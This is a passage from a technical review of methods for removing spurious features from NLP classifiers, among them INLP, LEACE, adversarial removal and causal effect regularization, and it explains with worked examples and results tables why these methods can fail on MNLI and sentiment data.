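Ravuru and Srivastava attribute the failure to the frozen layers. In their view, overlap and negation affect all three MNLI labels in different ways, and a new last layer cannot separate them. On CivilComments, where the features mostly point to one label, retraining the last layer worked best. The failure also depends on the model. For RoBERTa on MNLI, worst-group accuracy barely changed under the same procedure, going from 71.26% to 70.88%.

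The procedure is also unstable on BERT. When Ravuru and Srivastava used the settings from the original DFR paper, BERT's ordinary MNLI accuracy was 51.5%, 72.1% and 79.7% in three runs, while RoBERTa's stayed between 87.3% and 87.6%. The 24-point drop is therefore evidence against using this procedure to debias BERT, not against the choice of features.

### Why a probe can remove the wrong thing

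Erasure guided by a probe has a further problem, because the probe may rely on information about the label even when the unwanted feature alone would give it perfect accuracy. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved this for probes that maximise the margin, the distance between the decision boundary and the nearest examples. Standard training of a linear classifier approaches the maximum-margin solution if the classes are separable and training runs long enough.

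For example, suppose a representation has two numbers, one for profession (positive for doctors) and one for gender (positive for men). The last column shows the representation after one round of INLP.

| Person | Original representation | After one round |
|---|---|---|
| Male doctor | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Female doctor | (1, −3) | (2, −2) |
| Male nurse | (−1, 3) | (−2, 2) |
| Female nurse | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) |

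A probe that uses only the second number identifies gender perfectly, with a margin of 1. A probe that adds the two numbers is also perfect, but has a larger margin of 1.41. Training for the largest margin therefore produces a probe that weights profession and gender equally, and INLP removes that mixed direction.

Before the removal, a profession classifier that uses only the first number ignores gender and scores both doctors 1. Afterwards, the same classifier scores the woman 2 and the man 0, so the attempt to remove gender has made it depend on gender. All four points now lie on a single line that still carries some information about gender. The next round removes that line too, leaving everyone at (0, 0).

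LEACE would avoid the error in this example. The average man is at (0, 2) and the average woman at (0, −2), so they differ only in gender. But if most of the doctors were men, the averages would also differ in profession, and LEACE would alter the profession information too.

Kumar and colleagues tested INLP on classifiers meant to be clean, that is, not to use the unwanted feature. They trained each classifier only on examples with the same value of the feature, such as MNLI pairs without a negation word. Removing the feature from a clean classifier should make no difference. Yet on a two-label version of MNLI (contradiction or not), INLP eventually reduced RoBERTa's accuracy to chance whenever negation was correlated with the label in the data used for removal. On two Twitter datasets, where the unwanted features were the author's gender and race, accuracy fell below 60%.

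Stopping early does not reliably solve the problem. In an artificial task, the label was whether a sentence contained a number word, and the unwanted feature was the sentence's length. When the two agreed in 80% of examples, accuracy began to fall at the seventh step of INLP (step 27 on the graph). By then, changing the length moved the classifier's prediction by about 25 percentage points, more than before the removal started. Because the researchers changed the length itself, this is direct evidence that the classifier had come to rely on it more. The result also undermines amnesic probing, which treats a drop in accuracy after removal as a sign that the model used the feature.

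Adversarial removal trains the model and a probe together. The probe is trained to detect the feature, and the model is trained to predict the label while preventing the probe from succeeding. It is hard to tell when the feature has been removed. If the feature and the label agree in 80% of examples, a probe can detect the feature with 80% accuracy from a representation that contains only the label, so that accuracy doesn't show whether removal has worked. Kumar and colleagues also proved that, under certain assumptions, a representation that keeps the feature can have the same probe accuracy as one that removes it but a larger margin on the main task, in which case training would favor keeping the feature.

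They applied adversarial removal to a clean MNLI classifier and tracked a spuriousness score:

score = |1 − (classifier's accuracy on the minority group) / (clean classifier's accuracy on it)|.

The minority group contains the examples where negation points to the wrong label. If a clean classifier scores 80% on it and the classifier being tested scores 60%, the spuriousness score is 0.25. The score was low at first but rose once adversarial training began. Kumar and colleagues interpret this rise as the classifier starting to use negation.

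This is weaker evidence than the sentence-length result. General damage to the classifier would also lower its accuracy on the minority group. During adversarial training, the model also continues to learn the main task from data where negation predicts the label, so it could learn the shortcut despite the adversary. The artificial task offers some support for the score, which had a correlation of 0.83 with the effect of changing the sentence length. Whatever the cause, the method failed to preserve a clean classifier.

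### Punctuation and word overlap

Removing a feature that the label depends on can do harm, even if nothing else is removed. In MNLI, Joshi and colleagues compared a feature irrelevant to the label, a "!!" planted at the end of the hypothesis, with word overlap, which they class as necessary.

One experiment split premise-hypothesis pairs by whether they had a feature, balanced the labels within each group, then trained RoBERTa-large on one group and tested it on the other. Models trained on pairs with "!!" or on pairs without it did about equally well on both groups. For overlap, one group had more than 80% of the hypothesis's words in the premise and the other had less than 20%. Models trained on high-overlap pairs did poorly on low-overlap ones, especially entailments, even though overlap had not predicted the label in training.

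Joshi and colleagues attribute this to the different knowledge each group requires. Inferring "It stayed cold for the entire week" from "It stayed cold for the whole week" requires only the knowledge that "whole" and "entire" are synonyms. Inferring that someone lives somewhere cold because they live in northern Canada requires knowledge about Canada. Balancing the labels does not provide the knowledge a model would have learned from the missing examples.

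However, the two features differ in more than their necessity. Adding "!!" leaves the rest of a pair unchanged, while high- and low-overlap pairs differ in many ways. A naturally occurring irrelevant feature, such as topic, might also divide the data into groups that require different knowledge.

In a second experiment, they used INLP to erase each feature from RoBERTa-large models trained on balanced data, then trained a new linear classifier for the task on what remained. Erasing "!!" had little effect on accuracy. When they erased overlap, the probe's accuracy dropped sharply after about 300 rounds, and task accuracy dropped with it. They reported results for the worst-affected group, high-overlap pairs that are not entailments.

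This result is more convincing because the data was balanced. In Kumar and colleagues' MNLI experiment, INLP did not reduce the classifier to guessing when negation and the label were uncorrelated. Joshi and colleagues had also removed the correlation between overlap and the label, so the probe is less likely to have picked up one in place of the other. A better explanation is that the model predicts from a combination of overlap and other information, which erasure destroys.

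LEACE caused similar damage in UNMASK's MNLI trial, where the erased features included overlap and negation. BERT lost about 15 points of ordinary MNLI accuracy. On HANS, its accuracy on the three types of false entailment rose from 1–10% to 34–50%, but its accuracy on true entailments fell to 72%, compared with over 97% for every other method. Some of the apparent gain in robustness therefore came from predicting entailment less often.

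A probe would be a poor test of whether balancing had worked. Joshi and colleagues used a compression score to measure how easily a probe could extract each feature, with higher scores for easier features. Balancing lowered the score for "!!" from 47.6 to 10.2, but the probe was still 97.7% accurate. Product of experts lowered it only to 42.9, and a related method, debiased focal loss, raised it slightly to 48.5. All three methods slightly raised the score for overlap, from 3.5 to between 3.6 and 4.2. A model must represent "not" to interpret "not good" correctly, so successful debiasing may make a necessary feature easier to extract.

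### Matching the model to the label

An alternative is to estimate how much each feature affects the true label and train the model to respond by the same amount. Nobody then has to decide whether a feature is spurious. Kumar, Deshpande and Sharma (2023), in *Causal Effect Regularization*, define the effect as

effect = P(label if we set the feature to present) − P(label if we set it to absent).

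For each training example, they create a version with the feature changed and add a penalty to the usual training error:

penalty = (change in the model's prediction − estimated effect)².

In one dataset, the label is the sentiment of a tweet and the feature is its author's race. The true effect should be zero, so the penalty discourages any change in the prediction when GPT-3 rewrites the tweet to suggest a different race. If a feature has an effect of 0.3, the penalty encourages the prediction to change by 0.3 when the feature changes.

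Estimating the effect requires assumptions about how the labels arose. A researcher can estimate it when annotators base their labels only on the text and the researcher can generate realistic versions of the text with the feature changed. The researcher can also do without such versions after recording every feature that affects the label. An unrecorded cause of both the feature and the label may make estimation impossible. The method is also not guaranteed to work when the label comes first and shapes the text, as when someone decides on a star rating and then writes a review to match.

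Errors in the estimated effect of a feature can be large. In an artificial dataset with a hidden common cause, the true effect of the spurious feature was zero, but two estimators gave 0.49 and 0.58 when the feature agreed with that cause in 90% of examples. At 99% agreement, they gave 0.67 and 0.70. When the common cause was recorded, the estimates at 99% agreement were 0.22 and 0.15.

Kumar and colleagues prove that, in a simple linear model, the method works as long as the estimated effects of genuine causes are sufficiently larger than those of spurious features. But the proof uses a different penalty, which shrinks a feature's weight more when its estimated effect is smaller. The penalty used for neural networks pushes the model's response to a feature toward the estimated effect, so an estimate of 0.67 for a spurious feature trains the model to keep responding to it. This can still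 be an improvement if standard training would produce an even larger response.

In experiments on artificial sentences, altered images of digits and the tweets, models trained with the method responded less to the spurious feature than models trained with any other method compared. Their accuracy, averaged over examples that followed the correlation and examples that broke it, was similar to or better than that of standard training. On the tweets, a competing method was more accurate but relied on race more than standard training did, so choosing a method by accuracy alone would have increased the unwanted reliance.

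Using an average effect creates a problem for words such as "not". In Eisenstein's balanced grammar, the effects of negating the verb average to zero. A model that classified every review correctly would change its prediction by +1 or −1 whenever the verb was negated and incur a penalty of 1, while a model that ignored negation would incur no penalty. The method would therefore discourage the model from using a word on which every label depends.

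### Choosing words by necessity and sufficiency

In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations via Counterfactual Contrastive Learning*, Cheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) identify another weakness of average effects. In Kindle book reviews, the estimated effect of a positive word was 0.547 when the rest of the text had equal numbers of positive and negative words, but only 0.239 when the rest had three more positive words than negative ones. A cut-off based on the average effect could therefore reject "excellent" because it often appears alongside other praise.

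They instead rank words by the sum of their probabilities of necessity and sufficiency. Let p₁ be the probability of a positive label with the word and p₀ the probability without it, given the same surrounding text. For a positive word,

necessity = (p₁ − p₀)/p₁ and sufficiency = (p₁ − p₀)/(1 − p₀).

Suppose "excellent" raises the probability from 50% to 95% in an otherwise balanced review, and from 85% to 95% in an already favourable one.

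| Rest of the review | Effect | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.90 |
| Already favourable | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.67 |

The word's necessity shrinks almost as much as its average effect, because other praise makes the word redundant. Its sufficiency shrinks less, so any advantage over average effects probably comes mostly from the sufficiency half of the score.

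The necessity formula is the one from Tian and Pearl, applied to a single context. Both formulas again assume no confounding and that the word never pushes the label in the opposite direction. They also require every context to have some chance of occurring both with and without the word. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that a word can push the label the other way, as when "not" comes before "excellent". The method is therefore better suited to sentiment words than to negation in natural language inference.

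To train a classifier, the method ranks candidate words and treats a fixed share, 20% in the best setting, as causes of the label and the rest as spurious. Training then keeps a sentence's representation close to that of a copy without the spurious words, and far from that of a copy without the causal ones. (The formula in the paper has the signs of these two terms reversed.) Because the share is fixed, the method labels some words spurious even if all the candidates are legitimate.

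They trained three language models on one sentiment dataset and tested them on another, in six combinations. Averaged over the 18 results, accuracy was about 2 points higher than with standard training and 0.9 points higher than with TarNet, a method that estimates average effects. The gains suggest that the selected words transfer better between datasets, but accuracy does not show whether the right words were selected.

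An earlier paper, *Revealing the Limitations of Exploiting Causal Effects to Resolve Linguistic Spurious Correlations* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2025), tested the selection of spurious words directly. It used words that people had labelled as causal or spurious in two review datasets and two sets of toxic comments. The table shows, for each method, the share of words selected as spurious that people had also labelled as spurious. The last row assumes that the methods chose only among the labelled words.

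| Method | IMDB | Kindle | Toxic comments | Toxic tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average effect | 34.8% | 44.5% | 42.1% | 62.5% |
| Necessity and sufficiency | 39.3% | 45.4% | 28.9% | 61.1% |
| Necessity and sufficiency, with a classifier trained on human labels | 46.1% | 41.2% | 63.2% | 75.0% |
| Choosing at random | 34% | 54% | 39% | 62% |

Without human labels, necessity and sufficiency did better than average effects on the reviews but worse on the toxic comments and tweets. The differences for Kindle and the tweets are one word each. Neither approach was clearly better than choosing at random. Adding human labels improved three of the four results, but much of the reason for estimating effects was to avoid needing someone to identify the spurious words.

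The effects of rare words are also hard to estimate, because a dataset may contain few examples of them. *Text Embedding as Treatment* (Cheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) therefore represents each word by an embedding, a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, instead of recording only whether it is present. One trained model can then estimate effects for many words, including new ones, by learning from words with similar embeddings. However, words with similar embeddings can affect the label differently, so the estimates for new words depend on how well the model generalises.
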